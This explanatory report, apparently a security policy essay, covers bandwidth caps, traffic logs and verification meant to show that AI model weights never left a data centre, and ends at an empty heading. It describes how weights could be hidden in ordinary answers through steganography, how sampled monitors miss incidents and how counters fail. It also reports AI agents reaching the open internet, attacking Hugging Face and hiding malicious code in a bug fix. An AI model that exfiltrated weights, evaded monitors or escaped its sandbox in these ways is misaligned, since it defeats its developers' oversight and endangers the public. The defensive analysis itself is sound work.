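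*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested the approach on real conversations between people and chatbots. With Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the weaker model, the compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) was 0.18. The researchers then trained adapters, small add-ons that each specialise the model in one topic, for ten topics such as programming and fiction. With the right adapter, the average ratio fell to 0.09. Programming improved most, from 0.28 to 0.10. In practice, software has to choose the adapter from the customer's prompt. It picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the average ratio was still 0.10 because even an adapter for the wrong topic usually helped.

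A ratio of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token, 14 times what Greenblatt assumed in his GPT-6 example. At that rate, his 8 billion books take up about 140 TB instead of 10 TB.

The owner can save more bandwidth by letting the wording change. In another test, the strong model rewrote its answers as briefly as possible before compression, which brought the ratio to between 0.034 and 0.039. The answers were solutions to maths and programming problems, which compressed to 0.073 without rewriting, so rewriting roughly halved the compressed size. Customers might object to getting a terser answer than the model first wrote, and rewriting can also introduce errors.

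### Ten yes/no questions

The most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its solution. Opus, the largest model in the family, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions as the outer copy. Ten bits are 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus.

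The method often fails. On easier tests, it solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and stronger models had got right, and on harder tests it solved 7% to 38%. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct answer when it replied to the questions, which it would not have for a real customer's problem.

Haiku achieved much of the improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, so that nothing had to cross the boundary, it recovered 29% of the algebra problems, compared with 28% when Opus answered. On AIME, a competition maths test, Haiku recovered 11% alone and 7% with Opus. Opus helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but only raised the figure from 6.5% to 7.9%. Haiku sometimes asked Opus to confirm each step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, and was sometimes too confused to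 ask about the real mistake.

The table converts these ratios into copy times, using Rinberg's assumption of 1 TB of uncompressed text a day. In each case, the limit equals the compressed volume and the thief uses all of it. The last column shows how long the copy would take if the weights were compressed 16x, to 62.5 GB.

| Method | Size after compression | Time for a 1 TB copy | Time for a 62.5 GB copy |
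|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Weaker model | 0.18 | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| Weaker model with the right adapter | 0.09 | 11 days | 17 hours |
| Rewriting first | 0.034–0.039 | 26–29 days | 1.6–1.8 days |
| Ten yes/no questions | 0.0006–0.004 | 250–1,670 days | 16–104 days |

The first two compression methods are the closest to deployment, because customers get exactly the text that the strong model wrote. However, both copies of the weaker model must calculate identical probabilities. Different chips or different groupings of requests can change the rounding slightly, and after one mismatch the rest of the message may decode to nonsense. Restarting the encoding at intervals limits the damage to one block, but the researchers regard the problem as unsolved. The owner also has to run the weaker model over every answer twice, once to compress it and once to decompress it.

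Rewriting needs little new technology and might suit customers who want only a correct result. Rinberg considers the question method not ready for production. It could still handle some answers while one of the other methods handles the rest, but the answers it failed on would make up most of the traffic. If the questions worked for half of all answers and the rest went out at a ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.046 and sending out a 1 TB copy of the weights would take 22 days. If they worked for nine answers in ten, it would take about 93 days.

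Compression extends the period over which an inspector can use the logs to prove that the weights never left. The facility that sent out 400 GB every 30 days passed 1 TB after 75 days. If all of that data were text and the owner compressed it to 9% of its size, the total would take more than two years to reach 1 TB, but only 52 days to reach 62.5 GB. The inspector doesn't have to trust the compression software, because the meter counts whatever crosses the boundary.

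The number of users makes a bigger difference. If an owner restricts a model to 1,000 researchers who each receive 10 million tokens a month, they receive about 1.8 GB a month in total after compression to 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, it would take almost three years to reach 62.5 GB. Google's estimated API output, at the same compression, would pass that figure in under two hours.

### What can stay inside, and what adds to the traffic

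Some of what a model writes never needs to leave the data centre. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a customer often needs only the answer. A developer may also generate several answers and keep the best one. Greenblatt would keep the reasoning and the rejected answers inside the data centre, where another AI system could check them. This is harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, because a later step may refer to earlier text. The data centre would then have to store that text and keep track of it.

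The developer's own researchers can also work inside the capped network. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI* reports Altman as saying that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month. If a tenth of that is output, one such person accounts for 20 GB of text a month, and fifty account for 1 TB. Greenblatt proposed an intermediate data centre next to the one with the weights, where approved researchers could use the model through local machines. Both centres would have capped connections to the outside, and the cap between them could be looser. Much research would fit this arrangement because its data never has to leave the local network. An inspector would also have to meter the intermediate centre's outside connections, since anything that reached that centre could leave through them.

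Short messages lose some of these savings. Customers like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so the facility sends it in pieces. Ten tokens at 0.1 bits each make 1 bit of content, but ordinary internet protocols add at least 320 bits of headers to each packet. An egress limit that counts whole packets would therefore mostly measure headers. To reduce this overhead, Greenblatt suggested putting the next ten tokens from each of 128 answers into one message and writing a new protocol with very short labels.

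Images, audio and video push the total up much faster than text. A minute of speech at 32 kilobits per second takes 240 kilobytes, while the roughly 200 tokens spoken in that minute take 400 bytes. The owner can avoid this by sending the text out and converting it to speech in the outer data centre. Video traffic is harder to reduce. A ten-second clip at 5 megabits per second takes about 6 megabytes, as much as 3 million tokens of text, and a million clips a day add 6 TB. These files are already compressed, so compressing them further saves less.

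Pichai reported a 40% rise in the number of daily users making videos in the Gemini app after Google launched Omni, a model that generates video, in May 2026. If a separate, less sensitive model makes the video, the owner can run that model outside the boundary and have the protected model send it only a written description. If the protected model makes the video, the owner must raise the limit or stop offering video from that facility.

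### When the owner moves the weights

An owner also has to move the weights, and any limit low enough to stop a thief will also block that transfer. Delivering a 1 TB model to another site within a day requires 93 megabits per second, about 730 times the two-year limit. If the owner raises the general limit for the delivery, an intruder who is already inside can use the extra bandwidth. The delivery therefore needs a separate route, such as the encrypted physical media in the draft SL5 standard, and its own entry in the records.

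Deployment is the most frequent case. Sending a new model to ten sites moves 10 TB, and the owner repeats this for every major update. If the files go over a metered network, the inspector can subtract the transfers that the declared sites confirm receiving:

unexplained egress = total egress − confirmed transfers

But this subtraction has to be precise, because a 62.5 GB copy is only 0.6% of 10 TB, while packet headers alone add nearly 3% to a large transfer. The owner would have to measure the files separately from the traffic around them, or use a line that carries nothing else. Confirmation from the receiving site doesn't show that nobody made a second copy on the way. Encryption protects an honest owner against someone who taps the cable, but a dishonest owner has the keys and could decrypt that second copy. Starting on the day of delivery, the inspector also has to add each receiving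 site's egress to the count.

An owner may keep a backup of the model in another building in case of fire, and can encrypt it so that nobody there can run it. But a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, and no egress limit can stop someone from sending out that little data. Anyone who has the key and can get at the backup has the whole model. The backup site therefore needs its own meter and guards, even if its staff never see the key. Its egress limit can be far lower than that of a site with customers, except when the owner has to restore the model after an accident. Restoring the model, like making the backup, means transferring all of it, and the main site's records may be damaged at the time.

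Training across several sites creates the largest flows. Pichai said Google's Virgo Network can join a million AI chips at multiple data centre sites into one supercomputer. Chips that train a model together must exchange their changes to the parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one complete exchange is 2 TB, and even one an hour is 48 TB a day in each direction. An inspector who only counts bytes can't distinguish this traffic from sending the model itself, because the sites need to share the changes or the updated weights.

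The practical solution is to draw one boundary around all the training sites and treat the cables between them as internal. The egress limit then applies only where data leaves the group. The owner has to protect the cables along their whole length, and the inspector needs evidence that everything entering a cable at one end goes only to the site at the other.

A site that only trains models avoids most of these problems. It doesn't send text to customers, so Greenblatt suggested giving it even stricter upload limits than a site that serves the public. The byte count could then give strong evidence that the weights never left during the months of training, but much weaker evidence after the owner moved the model to a second site to serve customers.

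## How are limits enforced and traffic recorded, and who does this now?

The protection that egress limits and traffic records give depends on which equipment enforces the limits or keeps the records, and on who can change that equipment. Limits can be enforced and traffic recorded at several points along the route data takes out of a facility.

An AI chip computes each byte of a model's answer and passes it to the host, the ordinary computer that controls the chip. The host's operating system puts the byte into a packet with others and sends the packet to a network card. The packet then crosses several switches, which connect the servers, and a firewall or router at the edge of the facility. Finally, a transceiver turns the electrical signal into pulses of light and sends them down a fibre to the outside.

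Weights sent over the network would take the same route. The owner could cap or count that traffic at any of these points, but a large facility may have thousands of servers and only a few outside fibres, so a limit near the fibres has to be enforced in far fewer places.

### Limits along the route

Common server operating systems can limit how fast the machine sends data. A usual method is the token bucket, whose tokens are permits to send and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. Permits build up at a rate r, to a maximum of b, and each byte uses one. Over a period t, the server can send at most

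b + r × t

bytes. If b is 1 GB and r is 100 GB a day, at most 101 GB can leave in one day and 3,001 GB in 30 days. The allowance for bursts lets the server respond quickly to a rush of customers but adds almost nothing to the monthly total.

Anyone with administrator rights on the server can remove this software limit with a command. Intruders usually try to get those rights, and Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research assumes that they have them on every inference server. The limit gives no protection against intruders with administrator rights, but it still helps against accidents and against intruders who have only an ordinary user account.

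A switch or firewall can apply the same rule to the combined traffic of many servers by dropping or delaying the excess packets. An intruder who controls only the servers can't change the rule. They would also need a network administrator's password, a flaw in the device's software or a malicious update from its manufacturer. If the facility belongs to a cloud company, that company's staff may be able to change the rule too.

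A link that physically cannot carry more than the cap needs no rate-limit setting. Fibre can carry far more than any useful cap, so the limit has to come from a component at one end or a device in between. For example, a 100 Mbit/s link carries at most 1.08 TB a day. A simple serial connection at 115,200 bits per second, with the usual extra bits to mark the start and end of each byte, carries 11,520 bytes a second, so copying out 1 TB would take about 2.75 years.

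Many modern ports support several speeds. If a port runs at 100 Mbit/s only because someone configured it that way, the limit is still a software limit. A hardware limit requires at least one component on the path that can't go faster, whatever instructions it receives. To exceed that limit, someone has to enter the building and replace the component or run another cable around it.

Hardware limits are strong because they are hard to change, but this also makes them inconvenient. Standard network equipment comes in steps of 10, 100 and 1,000 Mbit/s, so an owner who needs 30 Mbit/s has to accept a limit of 100 or have custom equipment made. Demand also changes faster than facilities do. An owner whose traffic grew as fast as that of Google's APIs would have to replace the bottleneck repeatedly, each time with staff working on the most sensitive cable in the facility.

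The last option is a one-way link, often called a data diode. It has a light source at one end, a detector at the other and no return path. Greenblatt suggested one-way cables for incoming data, because a data centre may download far more than it uploads. He did not know how easy they would be to make, but manufacturers already sell such links to operators of power stations and military networks.

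One-way cables also eliminate the outbound traffic that downloads normally create. In ordinary internet traffic, the receiver confirms what has arrived, often with one 40-byte acknowledgement for every two packets of up to 1,500 bytes. At that rate, downloading 10 TB of training data would create about 133 GB of outbound acknowledgements, more than twice the size of a 1 TB model compressed 16x (62.5 GB). On a one-way link, the receiver can't acknowledge packets or request lost ones again, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting bits. The facility still needs a separate cable with a bandwidth cap for its output.

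A dishonest owner can defeat all four kinds of limit, since its staff can change the settings and open the cabinets. Hardware only makes tampering harder to do remotely and more likely to leave traces that an inspector can see.

### What the records contain

The simplest record is the interface counter, a running total that switches and routers keep of the bytes passing through each port. A flow log also records the bytes' source, destination and time of transfer. Sampled flows contain the same kind of information for a random selection of packets, such as one in a thousand, and software scales up the sample to estimate the total. Full capture stores every packet whole, usually with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

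The table compares them for a site that sends out 1 TB of text a day. It assumes answers of 4 kilobytes (about 2,000 tokens), one connection per answer and packets of 1,000 bytes.

| Record | Approximate storage per day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interface counter, read every minute | 23 kilobytes | Destinations and content |
| Flow log, 50 bytes per connection | 12.5 GB | Content |
| Sampled flows, one packet in 1,000 | 0.1 GB | Content and most short connections |
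| Full capture | 1 TB | The meaning of encrypted content, without the keys |

The byte-count argument requires only the simplest of these, a counter, but counters can give a wrong total. Older equipment stores the total as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 4.3 GB. A 10 Gbit/s line at full speed sends that much in 3.4 seconds, so someone who read the counter once a minute would miss most of the traffic. A 64-bit counter would take about 47 years to return to zero even at 100 Gbit/s. Counters also commonly return to zero when a device restarts, and administrators can often reset them.

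Flow logs help the owner's security team more, since a sudden 50 GB transfer to an unfamiliar address is easier to investigate than a slightly high total. However, a device can only log traffic that passes through it, and some cloud services omit certain kinds of traffic from their flow logs. Devices also tend to send flow records to the logging server without confirming delivery, so records can be lost when the network is busy. Numbering the records reveals these gaps but doesn't recover the missing data.

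Sampling measures total traffic accurately but captures little detail. At one packet in a thousand, the site in the table collects a million samples a day. If the packets are all the same size, the estimated total is usually within 0.2%, or 2 GB, of the true figure. But each answer takes only about four packets, so 99.6% of answers leave no sample. The estimate also depends on random selection, so if the party under suspicion chooses the samples, the estimate is no more reliable than that party's own claim about the total.

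Anthropic's checks on its own AI agents show how much a low sampling rate can miss. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, describes how Anthropic uses AI models to review samples of internal traffic for misbehaviour. The sampling rates range from 100% of traffic in one category to 0.02% in another. The cyber incidents that led the company to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in a category sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if an incident consists of ten requests and the monitor picks requests at random, it has a 98% chance of missing all ten. These monitors read content, but the same arithmetic applies to sampling traffic to count bytes.

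Full capture solves this problem, but a 100 Gbit/s line at full use would fill about 1.1 petabytes (1,100 TB) of storage a day. The archive would contain customers' private conversations and any weights that had been sent out, so the owner would have to guard it as carefully as the model. The archive would also let someone re-run the recorded answers later and check them for hidden data.

An owner can also check the flow log against the interface counter. The sizes in the log should add up to roughly the counter's total, after allowing for headers. If the counter shows 1 TB and the log accounts for only 800 GB, either the log is incomplete or some of the traffic was of a kind it doesn't cover. This check works best when different people run the two systems, since one person in charge of both could make the numbers agree.

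### Making a log tamper-evident

Intruders often delete the log entries that would reveal them, and a suspected owner might do the same before an inspection. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect such deletions, though it doesn't prevent them.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, typically 32 bytes. Changing anything in the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code under a good modern function. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

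code for entry i = H(code for entry i − 1, entry i)

where H is the hash function. Suppose that an owner's log for 31 March shows 1.4 TB of egress and that in June the owner changes the entry to 400 GB. This changes the code for that entry and every later one. The owner can recalculate them all in moments and produce a new chain that looks consistent. But if an inspector received the latest code on the evening of 31 March, the new chain won't reproduce it.

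The codes therefore protect the log only once someone outside the owner's control has them. If the owner hands over a code every midnight, it has up to a day to rewrite entries freely. Handing over a code every minute would mean sending only 46 kilobytes a day (1,440 codes of 32 bytes each).

Checking one entry in a long hash chain means recalculating every code from that entry to the next one the inspector holds. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code, the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs to a tree with a given root, the owner only has to supply the neighbouring code at each level, which is 28 codes, or 896 bytes, for the 250 million flow records in the table's example. The inspector can check one customer's record this way without seeing anyone else's.

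Neither method can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a faulty or rigged meter reports 400 GB when 1.4 TB has left, the chain preserves the wrong number. The chain also can't show that the log is complete, since traffic that never produced an entry leaves no gap. Fixed intervals help a little. If the owner has to submit a reading every minute, even when it is zero, an inspector can see that one is missing, though not whether the others are right.

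A failure at Anthropic shows how a log can be incomplete. According to rud.is, a setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biology content for the company's human-feedback vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting switched off the log of requests that the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people took part in about 133 million exchanges during that time. A hash chain over the log would have passed every check, because nobody had altered or deleted an entry.

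Anthropic could partly reconstruct what happened because it had kept transcripts separately. It had another model review them, and found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own authorised tests. An egress log needs a similar backup record, made by different equipment, that the same setting can't switch off.

### Several counters on one fibre

Greenblatt's proposal for Redwood Research would create that second record by putting splitters on the outgoing fibre. An optical splitter is a passive component that divides the light, sending part of it on to its destination and the rest to a counter. It has no software to hack or settings to change. Several splitters, or one with several outputs, would let separate counters measure the same traffic.

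The counters should have as little in common as possible. Greenblatt would make some of them with entirely different manufacturing processes, in case someone had hidden a backdoor in the usual hardware. He would also keep them off the internet and attach a screen to each, so that staff read the total in person. Because a device that only counts bytes is simple, he thought it might be possible to build many of them from scratch.

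Counting every packet is easier on a slow link. With the smallest standard packets, a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link can carry about 149 million packets a second, and counting them all takes specialised hardware. A 100 Mbit/s link can carry about 149,000, which a much simpler device can count.

When the counters disagree, it is safer to use the highest reading, because an undercount could hide a copy of the weights. An attacker then has to corrupt every counter, while one that reads too high causes only a false alarm. If an attacker had a 10% chance of corrupting each counter and the chances were independent, the chance of corrupting all three would be 0.1%. The chances wouldn't be independent if all three counters used the same chip, or if one technician had access to all of them, which is why Greenblatt wanted different designs.

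Splitters measure traffic but can't stop it, so the design still needs the slow cable. Neither covers fibre it isn't attached to, so he would bring everything, including data cables, electricity and people, into the building through a single entrance. He offered this as a rough sketch.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has said publicly that it uses egress limits to protect model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including more than 100 new security controls. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections for models that might significantly help people trying to make weapons such as biological ones. Many of the controls followed common practice, but Anthropic described the egress limits as "preliminary" and more unusual and experimental.

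Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other security. The phrase "over time" implies that the limits were not yet that low. The company also explained in its announcement that security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. The protection therefore combined a cap with detection and did not require a full copy to be impossible.

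Anthropic reported that limiting egress helped its staff detect and respond to threats, because they had to find out what data was leaving, where it was going and why. That seems plausible, since lowering a limit requires first identifying the legitimate traffic that would hit it. This benefit doesn't depend on the size of the cap. The company also raised the possibility of eventually moving the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and regarded the egress limits as preparation.

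Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists egress limits first among ten notable controls. It describes them as "network-level restrictions" that make a large theft of weights slower and easier to detect. This suggests limits set in switches, firewalls or cloud settings, though a slower physical link would also fit the description. Neither this list nor the 2025 account gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying the weights would take.

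The August 2026 risk report again lists ten controls, including egress limits. rud.is notes that Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, removed the caveats from the public version and did not identify the six. A reader can't tell whether the egress limits have a known gap. There are good reasons not to publish such a gap, but without that information the public statement is only evidence that a limit exists, not that it works.

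ASL-3 is also largely not meant to withstand the people best placed to switch the limits off. It covers criminals, corporate spies and employees with little access. It excludes states that specifically target the company, as well as "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. According to rud.is, the company said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods.

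In 2025, Anthropic began to require extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems. If those reviews cover the egress limit, one engineer can't quietly raise it. The company also planned to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls, which matters for a bandwidth cap because a single exempt server with a fast connection could send out the whole model.

When an AI developer rents hardware, the cloud company's staff may control the equipment that enforces a bandwidth limit. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this has to include teams at those three companies.

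Anthropic required its cloud partners to have equivalent security controls, such as audit logs and separate approval for access. Its examples did not include egress limits, but the list was not meant to be complete. An inspector would need to know whether the limits apply at every cloud site that holds the weights.

Evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is more indirect. In the draft SL5 standard, which includes a bandwidth cap, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, Vijay Bolina, for their contributions. They add that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. These contributions don't show that either company has installed a bandwidth cap.

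### Blocking destinations and capping volume

Firewalls more often control where traffic can go than how much can be sent. An owner can list the permitted destinations and block everything else. Several incidents in 2026 illustrate that destination filters and volume caps protect against different things.

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. It also describes a similar problem at Anthropic, which searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet.

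None of this shows that any weights left, but an agent can do serious harm with very little data. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one cyber test 122 times in late July with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. According to rud.is, models took action against real targets in ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix that it proposed to an open-source project. If such a change takes 10 kilobytes, it can be sent in less than a second even under the two-year limit of 127 kilobits per second.

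A destination filter, by contrast, does not limit how much data leaves. If the permitted destinations include a file-storage service, someone could send the whole model there at full speed without breaking the rule. Anthropic uses separate controls that prevent staff and software from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. The filter also cannot stop a permitted destination from passing data on to somewhere else.

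A failed filter may leave the byte-count argument intact, because the counter still records every byte if an agent reaches a forbidden site through the metered connection. But if the agent found a connection that the owner didn't know about, the counter may have missed the traffic as well. After each escape, the owner has to find out which route the agent used, because that matters more to the proof than which site it reached.

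The two protections also need different amounts of record-keeping. Finding out where agents went required searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, and The Next Web calls the resulting report a detailed account of "how expensive knowing is". The Next Web adds that existing and proposed duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. Checking whether enough data left to include the model requires only one number per cable, if the list of cables is complete.

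The changes Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* are mostly about behaviour. The company paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and some high-risk training stayed paused until staff could review it by hand. It also added an automated monitor to higher-risk training and extended its checks to most other internal use of AI agents. Such monitors might catch an agent that is preparing to steal weights, and a bandwidth cap is useful in the cases they miss.

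### The SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard combines the two protections more strictly than the measures Anthropic has described. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The task force aims to ensure that AI companies can reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. The first draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware.

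The standard places two boundaries around the weights. The outer one encloses the SL5 Network, where a company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, so there are no permitted external destinations to filter. It can include several buildings joined by encrypted links. The weight enclaves are inside this network, and the bandwidth cap applies at their boundaries. A thief who used only the network would have to get a copy of the weights through the cap, and the copy would still be inside the air gap.

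The SL5 draft, which adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, places the cap under SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST's version of this control lists many possible methods, including disconnecting unneeded links and looking for unusual patterns of traffic, and requires regular tests at intervals that each organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add "hardware-enforced rate limiting" on data leaving a weight enclave, and treat monitoring, traffic analysis and searches for hidden messages as extra layers.

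The hardware requirement is consistent with the rest of the draft. A related control, SC-49, requires AI chips to block the host computer from reading sensitive memory, even when the user has full administrator rights on the host. In its explanation of that control, NIST rates hardware enforcement as stronger than software enforcement. The same reasoning applies to a bandwidth cap, because an intruder who has taken over the enclave's computers should still be unable to raise it.

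Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a company to get more of its model's value from internal research than from customers, so the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. The draft's condition that models be much larger than the outputs leaving the enclave is meant for this internal use and looks unrealistic for public services.

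Fifty internal users as active as OpenAI's heaviest user would together produce about 1 TB of text a month. Sending that out of an enclave would require about 3.1 Mbit/s, some 24 times the limit at which copying 1 TB would take two years. Compressing the text to 9% of its size would reduce this to about 0.28 Mbit/s, which still exceeds the limit.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing outbound traffic by keeping the systems that use the most data inside the enclave and sending out only results. The strong model could also write a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. A plan of 2,000 tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, whereas the code, logs and intermediate text from the experiment might take many megabytes. It is unclear whether the weaker models could do the work well enough.

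Training across several sites could become impractical because each enclave is confined to one facility and large transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The sites would normally exchange updates far more often than someone could carry a drive between them. The draft mentions training with one exchange a day as a speculative alternative. It also leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

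The draft standard covers records much less thoroughly than it covers the bandwidth cap. It calls for bandwidth accounting, but it explicitly calls for tamper-evident logging only for checks on the software that runs on AI chips. A company could therefore meet the requirements for the cap without producing an egress log that an outsider could check later. This is reasonable for a standard meant to prevent theft, because the company wants the limit to work and doesn't need to prove to a suspicious inspector that it does.

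*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice doesn't reach SL5 and that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

The draft also leaves open how to provide backups for encryption devices that fail closed, meaning they cut the connection when they stop working. A bandwidth limiter must also be designed to fail either open or closed. If it fails open, a single broken part removes the cap, while failing closed stops all output from the enclave, and staff under pressure to restore service may be tempted to replace the limiter with a faster cable.

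## Could weights leave hidden inside permitted answers?

Weights could in principle leave through steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary. An answer with hidden data can have exactly as many bytes as one without, so a meter can't tell them apart. The byte count still shows that no useful copy has left while total egress is below the size of the smallest useful copy, but a busy site passes that total within hours or days. After that, the strength of the evidence depends on how much of the permitted traffic could have carried hidden data.

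A language model's answers can carry hidden data because software called a sampler picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. The hero of a story might be named Anna or Maria, and the customer can't tell whether chance or someone in control of the server picked the name. A person who controls many such choices can use them to pass on information.

How much hidden data an answer can carry depends on how unpredictable its text is. The usual measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode a token, where a token of probability p takes −log2(p) bits. Rinberg and colleagues restate the standard result that a hidden message can't contain more bits than the entropy of the text if the text has to keep its normal statistics and the recipient has to read the message without errors.

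Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that if ordinary cryptography is possible, then so is a form of steganography that comes close to this limit and that no efficient test of the text alone would flag much more often than it flags honest text. An inspector who sees only the answers can therefore limit the hidden data but can't count on finding it.

In the compression experiments with chatbot conversations, the best lossless method needed about 1.4 bits per token. No lossless method can average fewer bits than the text's entropy, so honest answers of that kind can hide roughly 1.4 bits per token at most, although each token takes up 16 bits in transit.

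### How long a hidden copy would take

Brown and colleagues estimate the time for an outside attacker who has taken over an inference server. The owner inspects all outgoing traffic for the expected format, so the attacker has to hide the weights in answers and collect them through customer accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits,
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression,
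- E is the number of bits that each account receives per day,
- N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

Their example is a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 TB. They set c at 1/32, which leaves half a bit per parameter. They assume the service has 100 million daily users and that an attacker could control at most 0.2% of them, or 200,000, before the activity became obvious. Earlier research had hidden up to 5 bits in each word of text, and a word takes up 40 to 48 bits, so they set s at 0.1.

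If each account receives ten pages of text a day, E is 240,000 bits. The compressed copy is 9 × 10^11 bits and the attacker receives 4.8 × 10^9 hidden bits a day, so receiving the whole copy takes about 188 days. Without compression, it would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The table also includes the richer kinds of output that Brown and colleagues consider.

| What each account receives per day | Size | Uncompressed copy | Copy compressed to 1/32 |
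|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus 1 image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One image a day cuts the time from six months to less than four days, because the image is fifty times as large as the text. Only the text value of s is based on research. Brown and colleagues used the same value, one tenth, for images, speech and video for simplicity, and thought the real share might be higher. If media are produced outside the protected boundary, the first row of the table applies again.

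Two of the inputs probably favour the attacker. A small test model compressed to half a bit per parameter lost a good part of its ability, and at the safer 1.15 bits the text-only copy would take 431 days to send. The second input, five bits per word, is about 3.8 bits per token. That is well above the 1.4 that normal chatbot text can hide, so the altered text would be measurably less predictable than usual. At 1.4 bits per token, the copy compressed to 1/32 of its original size would take around 480 days.

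The weakest part of Brown and colleagues' model is its treatment of detection. They assume a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day, at which the compressed text-only attack succeeds 83% of the time and the uncompressed one 0.2% of the time. Because the daily chance is fixed, moving more data per day doesn't increase the daily risk. In the model, an attacker who doubles the number of accounts finishes in half the time and is less likely to be caught, but in reality twice as many suspicious accounts should be easier to notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and their limit of 200,000 accounts is a crude substitute for a detection risk that rises with the number of accounts.

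If the daily chance of detection instead rose in proportion to the number of accounts, doubling the accounts would halve the time but double the daily risk, leaving the overall chance of success about the same. Speed would no longer help, but compression still would, because a copy 32 times smaller needs 32 times fewer suspicious answers. The paper's success rates therefore don't hold under this more realistic assumption, but its main conclusion does.

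A dishonest owner isn't limited to 200,000 accounts. If an accomplice could receive all of the service's text, for example as a large customer or by copying the traffic outside the building, N would be 500 times larger and the time needed would fall from 188 days to nine hours.

### Filters that read the text

The crudest way to send weights is as long strings of numbers or nonsense, which the owner can block with simple rules about what an answer may look like. Rinberg and colleagues consider such rules trivial to install but easy to evade.

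Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed a stronger filter. It uses a small language model to measure the perplexity of all outgoing text, and blocks or flags any text that scores too high. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits per token, so text at 1.4 bits per token has a perplexity of about 2.6, while random tokens at 16 bits each have a perplexity of about 65,000.

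Karvonen pointed out that the filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If the owner let out 100 MB of flagged text each day, 2 TB of weights sent as nonsense would take 20,000 days to leave. Even compressed 16x, they would take more than three years.

One reader objected that an attacker can hide data in the entropy of natural text, which the filter lets through. The reader also argued that compression makes the filter redundant. If outgoing text is predictable enough to pass, the owner can compress it and lower the egress limit. The cable then enforces that limit without anyone having to recognise a bad message. Karvonen replied that the filter still helps against an attacker who controls only some of the machines, and that hidden data takes up more text when the text has to look natural.

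The objection seems right for an attacker who controls every inference server. At best, a filter cuts that attacker's rate from 16 bits per token to about 1.4, which makes the theft 11 times slower, and compressing the output achieves the same slowdown more reliably. A filter's one advantage is that an outside inspector can run it on traffic from a network tap without having the secret model. But customers' connections are normally encrypted, so the inspector would need either the keys or the text before encryption.

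### Re-running the answers

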